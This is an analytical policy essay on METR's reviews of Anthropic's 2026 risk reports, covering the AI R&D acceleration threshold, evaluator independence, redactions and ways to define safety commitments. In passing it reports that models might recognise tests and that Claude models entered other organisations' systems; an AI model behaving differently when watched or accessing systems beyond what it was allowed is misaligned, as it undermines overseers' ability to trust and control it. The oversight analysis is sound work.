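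The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, a concern METR had raised in March. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

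Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

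METR's agreement in October gives little reassurance about Anthropic's later models, because it relied on the limited ability of models at the time and each new model is likely to be more capable than the last. A safeguard that works on one model, by contrast, may also work on the next.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made METR's reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's staff had the same examples, so the difference was partly between readers of the public version and readers of the version that included them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing from it. Its feedback led to minor changes that didn't affect the review's conclusions.

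### Had the models crossed the threshold?

METR returned to automated research in November, and this time the wording of a rule mattered. At the start of 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration, measured by growth in the effective computing power used to train the world's best model (actual computing power, adjusted for better algorithms). That power had to grow, or be projected to grow, as much in one year as it would in two years at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024.

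Under the wording Anthropic adopted later that year, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff, or if automation has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration". This means that Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the normal pace.

The new wording is closer to what people worry about, since the danger comes from what models can do rather than the computing used to build them. But it is harder to apply, because the old comparison used a fixed period that anyone could look up, while the new one uses the pace expected without much help from AI.

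In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

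In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had also used the word "plausible" in private, so the two organisations' views were closer than their public documents suggest. They differed mostly in how they reported a central estimate just below the threshold. Anthropic reported that the models had not reached a factor of two, while METR reported that they might have.

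#### The evidence on acceleration

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

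The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's main indicators, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
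| Range under METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that most alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

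Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff were also not unanimous about the overall figure.

Some of the other evidence is about individual productivity rather than how fast Anthropic's models improve. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, and METR gave this little weight. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that Anthropic's researchers were individually more than twice as productive, because they were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. A researcher can be twice as productive without the company's models improving twice as fast, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for a computer, and many experiments fail.

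#### From a factor of 1.9 to a verdict

Even with an agreed figure, a reviewer would have to make several more decisions before applying the threshold.

METR's assessment describes October, while the risk report covers models up to 15 July. If the pace was still rising over the summer, a factor of two in October is compatible with a factor of 1.7 in July.

The threshold also requires automation to be the probable cause of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the total pace was 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. That is well short of the threshold if AI has to double the pace by itself, but the total of 1.9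 nearly meets it if the pace only has to double with AI as the main cause.

The comparison period matters just as much. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, when some researchers were already using AI to write code. If AI had sped up progress by 10% in that period, the factor relative to progress without AI would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1. But Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a time before late 2025. If Anthropic's progress was 20% faster in its best earlier stretch without much help from AI than in METR's period, the factor relative to that stretch would be 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6.

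The index covers only well-specified tasks with results that are easy to grade, while the rule's threshold refers to AI's overall capabilities. A reviewer who thought open-ended work had improved more slowly could accept the 1.9 figure and still find that overall progress had not doubled.

The strongest argument that Anthropic crossed the threshold rests on the words "observe or expect". A company that measures a factor of 1.97, and has reason to think it is rising, would seem to expect a factor of two fairly soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that it had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

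Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than its review. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that it looked as if the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". She and METR drew on much the same research, but her view came after the October figures and was not limited to the July models.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he agreed that AI was accelerating the company's work but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up. He did not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

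The threshold was an early warning, useful only if it came before the danger was high, so crossing it would not have meant that the models were about to cause a catastrophe. METR could consistently find that the risk was low and that the models might already have crossed the threshold. Crossing it also would not have forced Anthropic to stop work regardless of what its competitors did, since the company had dropped that promise in version 3 of its policy. In 2025, the main consequence of crossing a threshold for this kind of danger would have been a duty to argue in writing that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic was already publishing such arguments by August 2026, so a crossing would probably have immediately changed only what the company had to admit and justify. But it is important news for the public when a company says that AI has doubled the speed of its research, and the August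 report said the opposite.

### Which disagreements a revision could settle

Most of METR's objections were about weak evidence. Rewriting a report can't strengthen a weak test, although it can correct a miscount or define a vague word.

| Review | Point in dispute | Kind of disagreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Whether a bad aim would show in tests and written reasoning | Strength of evidence | Unresolved in the published report |
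| October 2025 | Whether weakness against trick instructions implies poor planning | Strength of evidence | Unresolved in the published report |
| October 2025 | Which tasks count as "complex" | Meaning, though of a claim and not a rule | Unresolved in the published report |
| March 2026 | Whether the alignment tests would catch misbehaviour | Strength of evidence | Open; Anthropic listed recognition of tests as a limitation in August |
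| May 2026 | A missing answer counted as negative | Facts | A recount would settle it |
| May 2026 | How much the staff survey proves | Strength of evidence | Open even after Anthropic's planned changes |
| May 2026 | Whether the danger includes acceleration before full automation | Meaning | Largely settled; Anthropic estimated the acceleration in August |
| October 2026 | Whether Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk | Strength of evidence | Open |
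| November 2026 | How much faster progress had become by July | Facts | Open; both sides are uncertain |
| November 2026 | Whether a factor of almost two crosses the threshold | Meaning | Open |

Resolving the disputes about evidence will require better experiments, and some of the disputes may last for years. Anthropic could settle what its threshold means much sooner, without new data, by stating which period it compares progress with, whether AI must account for the whole doubling, and what it will do when its best estimate is 1.97.

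## Independence, access and the right to publish

METR could say publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold because it had read the company's private risk report and was free to publish its main conclusions. Two weeks earlier, it had published another review under terms that would have let Anthropic veto the entire document. Developers and reviewers normally agree on such terms before the work starts, and the terms can determine whether anyone else learns that the developer and reviewer interpret a rule differently.

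A reviewer's reading of a rule can carry weight against the developer's reading only if the reviewer has independence, access and the right to publish. A reviewer is independent if it loses nothing important by disagreeing with the developer. It has access if it can see the evidence that the rule depends on. The right to publish lets it tell people outside the company what it concluded and why.

In the invented example, the developer gave twenty business customers early access to a model before outside specialists had finished attacking its safeguards. A reviewer who saw only the public product and the company's announcements would never hear about those customers. A reviewer who had all the records but hoped for next year's contract might accept the developer's view that early access is not a release. A reviewer who rejected that view but needed permission to publish might never be allowed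 to release the finding. In each case, the public would see no record of a breach.

### Money, friends and the next contract

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. California's SB 813 stops developers from making a verifier's fee depend on its findings, but even a fixed fee can sway a reviewer who hopes to be hired again. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a broader test in which an evaluator should neither hold equity in the company it evaluates nor depend on it financially or operationally.

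That test does not cover personal ties. Frontier AI is a small field, so reviewers may have studied, worked or lived with the people whose decisions they judge. Such ties probably matter more in disputes about interpretation than in disputes about facts, because it is easier to give a friend the benefit of the doubt over an ambiguous sentence than over a test that never took place.

The developer's power to end the arrangement can influence even a reviewer who takes no money. METR was unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), writing that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed and ran the assessment. METR let any company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering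 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A company's option to leave silently is more troubling than leaving out a weak claim, which is ordinary good editing. If a company had left, readers could not have known whether it objected to METR's findings or had never taken part.

### From the public product to the company's records

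Reviewers with the least access use the product that any customer can buy. Evaluators who test a model before its release see more, but often work in poor conditions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, which rules out large or thorough tests. Companies give this early access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) points out, so they can shorten or withdraw it.

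Reviewers can assess more when a developer gives them documents and answers their questions. In July 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a trial review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review.

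Embedded evaluators have the deepest access. They are outsiders who work inside a developer and can see nearly as much as an employee.

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the rule. An evaluator can check a threshold for hacking ability by testing the model. But Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress depends on how fast the company's unreleased models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from automation. A reviewer who cannot see internal data has no basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about whether that threshold has been met.

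Preparing records for an outsider can also expose a problem before the outsider reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases of similar severity. Without METR's involvement, Anthropic might have found the fourth case later or not at all.

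In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

### Vetoes, redactions and the right to mention them

A veto lets the developer stop a whole report, while a right of redaction lets it remove passages. Vetoes are worse for readers because they can distort the record without readers knowing. If two of five reviewers reject a developer's reading of a rule and the developer vetoes their reviews, readers see only the three reviewers who agree with it.

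Readers can tell that a review has been redacted only if the reviewer is allowed to say so. On 14 October 2026, METR set out its approach to risk assessment, including its policy on transparency. In line with that policy, METR had the right in its November work to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. With that disclosure, readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, though not what the developer removed.

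Some of that trust is unavoidable. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and argue that transparency alone cannot tell people how far to trust a developer. One solution is for an outsider to see the confidential details and report a conclusion. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Her objection is especially strong when the judgement is about what a rule means. If a reviewer decides that a factor of 1.97 counts as a doubling, but cannot explain what the figure measures, the next reviewer can cite that decision but cannot test or follow the reasoning behind it.

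### Three agreements between METR and Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR and Anthropic worked under three different sets of terms.

| | Review published 20 October | Embedded arrangement announced 15 October | Assessment published 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal version of one risk report | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, with a few exceptions | The private risk report, internal data and about fifteen interviews |
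| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No | Its stated right covered only non-public information |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part | Information in categories fixed beforehand | Any non-public information |
| What METR could say about removals | It reported that there were none | Whether it considered them justified | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

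The October review came out after the announcement, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started it under the older terms and expected different ones to govern future work. According to 春夏冬, they recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had left out of its public risk report.

Under the embedded arrangement, six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the internal design of its models. It says it withholds the design because evaluators also work with competitors, a leak would be damaging, and the design is seldom relevant to the risk, but it can approve an exception when the design is relevant. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

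The six work under an enforceable contract and separately from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets and reduces one conflict of interest, but may make it harder for the team to ask colleagues for a second opinion on an ambiguous rule.

Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses what information to share for a narrow investigation, and evaluators need its approval to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information. METR is in the highest tier, which gives evaluators access close to an employee's and much the same publication rights as the middle tier.

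Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into a category it may remove, such as sensitive intellectual property. The contract therefore shares a weakness with many safety frameworks, because two careful readers could apply some of its words differently and the developer's reading prevails. METR's protection is that it can publicly disagree with a removal and describe how much access it had.

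In the November assessment, METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

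On paper, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had under the embedded arrangement. The timing may explain the difference, since Bot Mutiny dates the start of the assessment to 12 August, two months before the announcement.

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was thus published in full, while the one with better terms had much of its evidence redacted, probably because METR saw far more commercial secrets in November. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's freedom. The November terms also let METR disclose something important about a rule. Brinsa recounts that the public learned Anthropic had been less sure in private that it was below a factor of two.

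Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for its spring 2026 assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company will follow Anthropic in embedding evaluators. The industry has no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each contract sets its own terms.

### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

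Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, whose tasks would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". He named METR as an example and cited bank supervision as a precedent. A few days later, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not.

Gyges considers METR's ties to Anthropic the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. Its managers' relationships would matter too, because managers control the auditors' careers.

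Another objection concerns money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that the tokens would be worth millions of dollars if METR sold them, but concedes that it never would.

The criticism of METR's donors relies on more indirect links. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of non-profit work on AI, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points to $10 million it recently received from a programme at RAND, a research institute. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme, and Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected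 the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges believes that only a fraction of METR's staff evaluate models. The six people at Anthropic are already about a sixth of METR's staff. Placing six at each of the four companies in the spring assessment would take 24 people, more than two-thirds of the organisation. METR also worries about its capacity. haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

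Finally, METR's staff know that Anthropic could ask them to leave. Gyges thinks Anthropic should instead have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Societies let some industries regulate themselves, and Gyges gives the examples of age ratings for films, television, music and video games. But AI developers, unlike the makers of those products, regularly warn that their products threaten human survival.

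Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the law and policy journal Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Some of Gyges's objections are stronger than others. The donors are several steps removed from METR's reviewers, and people who give money to AI safety may well want strict reviews, even of a company they have invested in. Gyges accuses Amodei of making the banking comparison in bad faith, but offers little evidence beyond the comparison's weakness. The objection about revocability is much harder to answer, because it would still apply if METR had no friends at Anthropic and ten times the staff.

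### What METR and Anthropic can say in reply

The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published. In October it sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, and in November it contradicted the company's public account of how close its models were to a threshold. A reviewer unwilling to upset its host is unlikely to have written either. METR may still give way on smaller points, and it admits in its spring report that concern for good relations affected some of its choices.

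METR also described the spring assessment as "not designed to provide robust accountability", while standing by its conclusions. Part of Gyges's case is similar, which suggests that the main disagreement is with Amodei's description of METR's role.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as other providers of access and tokens. Having several suppliers makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but no less dependent on the industry as a whole. Publishing the value of the tokens each year would let readers judge how much they matter.

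Anthropic replies that nobody could be publicly accountable without some private access, since part of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. It wants several evaluators in its highest tier, each publishing its own analysis, which would make any one evaluator's ties matter less. According to 春夏冬, the pooled or government funding that Anthropic called for in June does not exist yet, so the company is discussing a trial in which METR and other non-profits would pay for part of the embedded work themselves.

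Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in the partnership that METR lacks. That interest should also concern anyone worried about METR's friendships. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, partly because companies now select their own assessors. A clearinghouse could resolve the objections about money, but a developer could still refuse its evaluators access unless a law required it to let them in.

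### How bank supervisors differ

Anthropic's comparison with banking is sound on access. A large bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so supervisors place examiners inside it, who may notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. A frontier developer has the same advantage, and an evaluator who visits for two weeks is unlikely to learn as much as the developer knows.

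Bank examiners, however, act for a public authority. American supervisors can order a bank to end a practice, fine it and remove its managers, and the bank cannot turn examiners away. If a bank and its supervisor read a rule differently, the bank must normally comply with the supervisor's reading or challenge it through a legal process. Anthropic, by contrast, does not have to act on METR's view of its threshold.

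The comparison also shows that a reviewer can be paid by the company it reviews and still be independent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gets nearly all its money from fees on those banks, which they must pay whether or not they like its findings. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic decides whether METR's work there continues, so METR is less secure than the OCC in that respect.

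METR can tell the public what it thinks while a problem still exists, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about individual banks are mostly confidential. Legal power also does little good when supervisors hesitate to use it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

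### Who can hold a developer to a reading it rejects?

| | Paid auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | Embedded evaluator | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer | The law |
| What it can see | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Nearly everything the developer's risk team sees | Whatever it can lawfully demand, including weights and code |
| How the developer can end its role | By hiring a different auditor | By ending the arrangement | It cannot |
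| What it can do if the developer rejects its reading | Report a deviation | Publish its disagreement | Pursue a fine, which the developer can challenge in court |

A paid auditor in Illinois can put its interpretation of the rules on record, because the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report even if it dislikes the result. But the auditor cannot make the developer change its conduct, and the developer can look for a more agreeable auditor the following year. An auditor that expects this may object only to clear breaches and accept the developer's interpretation of ambiguous wording.

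An embedded evaluator will often have better evidence than the auditor but a weaker position. METR did about as much as an embedded evaluator can when it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had to respond to public criticism, but it did not have to accept METR's reading or say what would follow from it.

Of the three, only the regulator can impose its interpretation of a rule, subject to the courts. American attorneys general are in a similar position, but they must persuade a judge before a company is penalized. Regulators have few specialists and many companies to watch, and they may not learn of a disputed decision unless an insider has noticed it. They also have little reason to intervene when a threshold appears only in a voluntary policy.

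Evaluators and regulators could therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. An evaluator's contract could allow the evaluator to give its unredacted findings to a regulator that is bound to keep them secret. In the November assessment, an official could then have examined the evidence on acceleration without exposing it to Anthropic's competitors. The contract could also run for a fixed term. A developer that disliked an evaluator's reading could still end the contract early, but it would have to explain publicly why.

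## Ways to agree on what the rules mean

The best time for a developer and its reviewer to agree on what a rule means is before the reviewer sees any evidence, because neither side knows yet which reading will favour the developer. In the invented example, a developer that has not yet given any customer its model has little reason to object if the reviewer takes "release" to include early access. Once twenty customers have the model, the developer can't accept that reading without admitting a breach.

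The developer and the reviewer should agree only on what a rule means, and the reviewer alone should decide whether the developer complied. A developer that explains what it meant by "release" is clarifying its own promise, but if it also helps decide whether it kept the promise, it is judging itself. Reviewers who agree on the meaning may still reach different verdicts. For example, two reviewers who both count early access as a release may disagree about whether a customer's account was working before the specialists finished. Matching verdicts are also weak evidence that reviewers understand a rule in the same way, because reviewers who define "release" differently will still reach the same verdict if nobody outside the company had the model early.

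### Rewriting a promise so that a reviewer can check it

A developer can remove many ambiguities by rewriting each commitment in five parts: the trigger that makes it apply, the action it requires, the evidence the developer will keep, the deadline, and the tolerance, meaning how far the developer can fall short and still comply. Homewood and colleagues recommend adding a trigger to a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which said that the company "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions" on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. A version that a reviewer could check might look like this:

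| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model scores within 10% of a capability threshold, or two members of the risk team disagree in writing about whether it has crossed one |
| Action | The company obtains written opinions from at least two outside experts whom it has not paid in the past 12 months |
| Evidence | The questions, the material the experts received, their opinions, and the decision-maker's written response |
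| Deadline | Both opinions arrive at least five working days before the decision |
| Tolerance | Three or four days is a minor deviation; a decision with fewer than two opinions is a breach |

The company can still reject both opinions, as long as it records why. A reviewer could check most of this from dated emails.

The new version has its own disputable words, such as "expert", and a framework that defined every word would be unreadable. It makes sense to define only the words most likely to change a verdict. Rewriting also needs the developer's consent, and the developer's lawyers may prefer the vaguer wording.

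Sometimes a developer can't specify the action in advance because the science is still developing. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that such a developer should name the sources it will consult for new information, the method it will use to choose measures, and who is responsible for putting them in place. A reviewer could then check how the developer chose its measures.

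Other commitments describe continuing work with no single trigger. A developer can use a maturity scale for these, which rates a process from one to five. Homewood and colleagues apply one to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level one, the company does little or no forecasting. At level three, often the target, it follows a complete process every time and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. At level five, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. A company can use the scale to see what to improve, but the scale takes a lot of work to build, and two reviewers can still disagree about whether managers really use the forecasts.

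### Asking the authority that enforces the rule

If the text is a law or an official code, the public body that enforces it can publish guidance. The European Commission's report on risk responsibilities under the Code of Practice focuses on the measure that most needed clarifying. It considers wording, context and purpose, as well as two principles of EU law. Proportionality means that a duty should be no heavier than its purpose requires, and *effet utile* favours a reading that gives the rule some practical effect.

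A reviewer could apply the same method to "release" in the invented framework. The ordinary meaning is unclear, because companies speak of both public and limited releases. The context might help. If another clause mentions a "public release", then "release" alone probably means something wider. The purpose is to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers until specialists have tested the safeguards, which favours including early access. *Effet utile* also favours this wider reading, because under the narrower one the developer could give the model to thousands of customers before its public launch without breaking the promise. Proportionality might justify an exception for a few supervised testers. The method gives the developer specific reasons to answer, though it doesn't prove that the wider reading is correct.

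An advisory opinion answers one company's question before the company acts, so it is narrower than general guidance. Under the American law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department and ask whether prosecutors would take action. The department has 30 days to answer a complete request. If the opinion is favourable, the company is presumed to have obeyed the law unless prosecutors show otherwise. Few companies use the procedure, partly because they have to tell prosecutors about a plan that may be illegal.

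AI developers would probably be just as reluctant. They might be more willing if a developer and its reviewer could ask together and the authority published the answer without naming them. These opinions depend on the facts in the request, so a developer that left out the twenty customers could not rely on the answer. They also don't help with a purely voluntary policy, because no authority enforces it.

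California can still give more guidance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. Even a short list of terms that every framework should define, especially "release" and "substantially modified", would spare reviewers many arguments.

### Technical standards in late 2026

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed definitions, requirements or methods. Several AI standards exist, but reviewers cannot yet use any of them to determine whether a frontier developer kept a particular safety promise.

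The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and lists desirable outcomes under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the system of policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage AI, and independent bodies can certify organisations against it. In October 2026 the European Commission announced the official reference for EN 18286, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes as the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

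| Standard | State in late 2026 | What it helps to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Published in January 2023; voluntary | A common vocabulary for managing risk | What counts as a pass |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023; certification available | What a management system must contain | How much risk a developer may accept |
| EN 18286 | Official EU reference announced in October 2026 | Quality management for high-risk systems | Dangerous abilities of general-purpose models |
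| AEF-1 | In existence; critics dispute its independence rules | The conditions evaluators should work under | What a developer's promises mean |
| California's criteria for verifiers | Due by 1 January 2028 | Who qualifies for state designation | Which methods each verifier uses |

Certification can give the false impression that a developer and its reviewer agree on what the rules mean. A developer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and keep excellent records of who approved what, but still disagree with its reviewer about whether early access counts as a release.

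*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes AI assessment as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Part of the reason is technical. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build, and there is little agreement about the main risks. A committee can't standardise measurements until someone knows how to make them, but it could define terms like "release" or "without human help" within months, and every developer could then use those definitions in its framework.

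The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both of California's new auditing laws. It argued that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). But audits in Illinois begin in 2028 whether or not other standards are ready. A provisional Californian definition that others could later replace would be more useful to those auditors than none, although conflicting definitions would cause problems.

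### Trial audits and a test of agreement

In a trial audit, reviewers apply draft criteria to real or realistic records, and the developer faces no penalty for the result. Outside frontier AI, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that includes a table of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a maturity scale and a report template. The researchers tried it on real AI systems and interviewed six experts about it. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading companies join early pilots of the most demanding kinds of audit.

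A trial with one team can show whether the evidence exists and how long the work takes. Finding out whether a criterion means the same thing to different people requires two teams, working separately on the same evidence. Suppose that two teams judge 20 requirements:

| | Second team: met | Second team: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team: met | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| First team: unmet | 2 | 4 | 6 |
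| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The two teams agree on 15 of the 20 requirements, or 75% (11 that both judged "met" and 4 that both judged "unmet"). But if each team assigned its verdicts at random, keeping its own share of "met" verdicts, both would say "met" 14/20 × 13/20 = 45.5% of the time and "unmet" 6/20 × 7/20 = 10.5% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 56% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement the teams achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

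κ = (0.75 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.19 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. One widely used scale labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but the label is arbitrary, and moderate agreement is not very reassuring if each breach could cost a developer $1 million.

The two teams disagreed on a quarter of the requirements, but this is not visible in their totals. One team found that the developer met 70% of the requirements and the other found 65%, so a reader who saw only those figures would think the teams almost agreed.

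Kappa has weaknesses too. With only 20 requirements, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.86, so one small trial can't show that one set of criteria is better than another. Kappa can also be very low when nearly every verdict is the same, even if the teams mostly agree. If both teams found the same 18 requirements met, and each found one more met that the other found unmet, they would agree on 90% of the requirements, but kappa would be about −0.05. A trial should therefore include plenty of doubtful cases, and its report should give the full table of verdicts as well as kappa.

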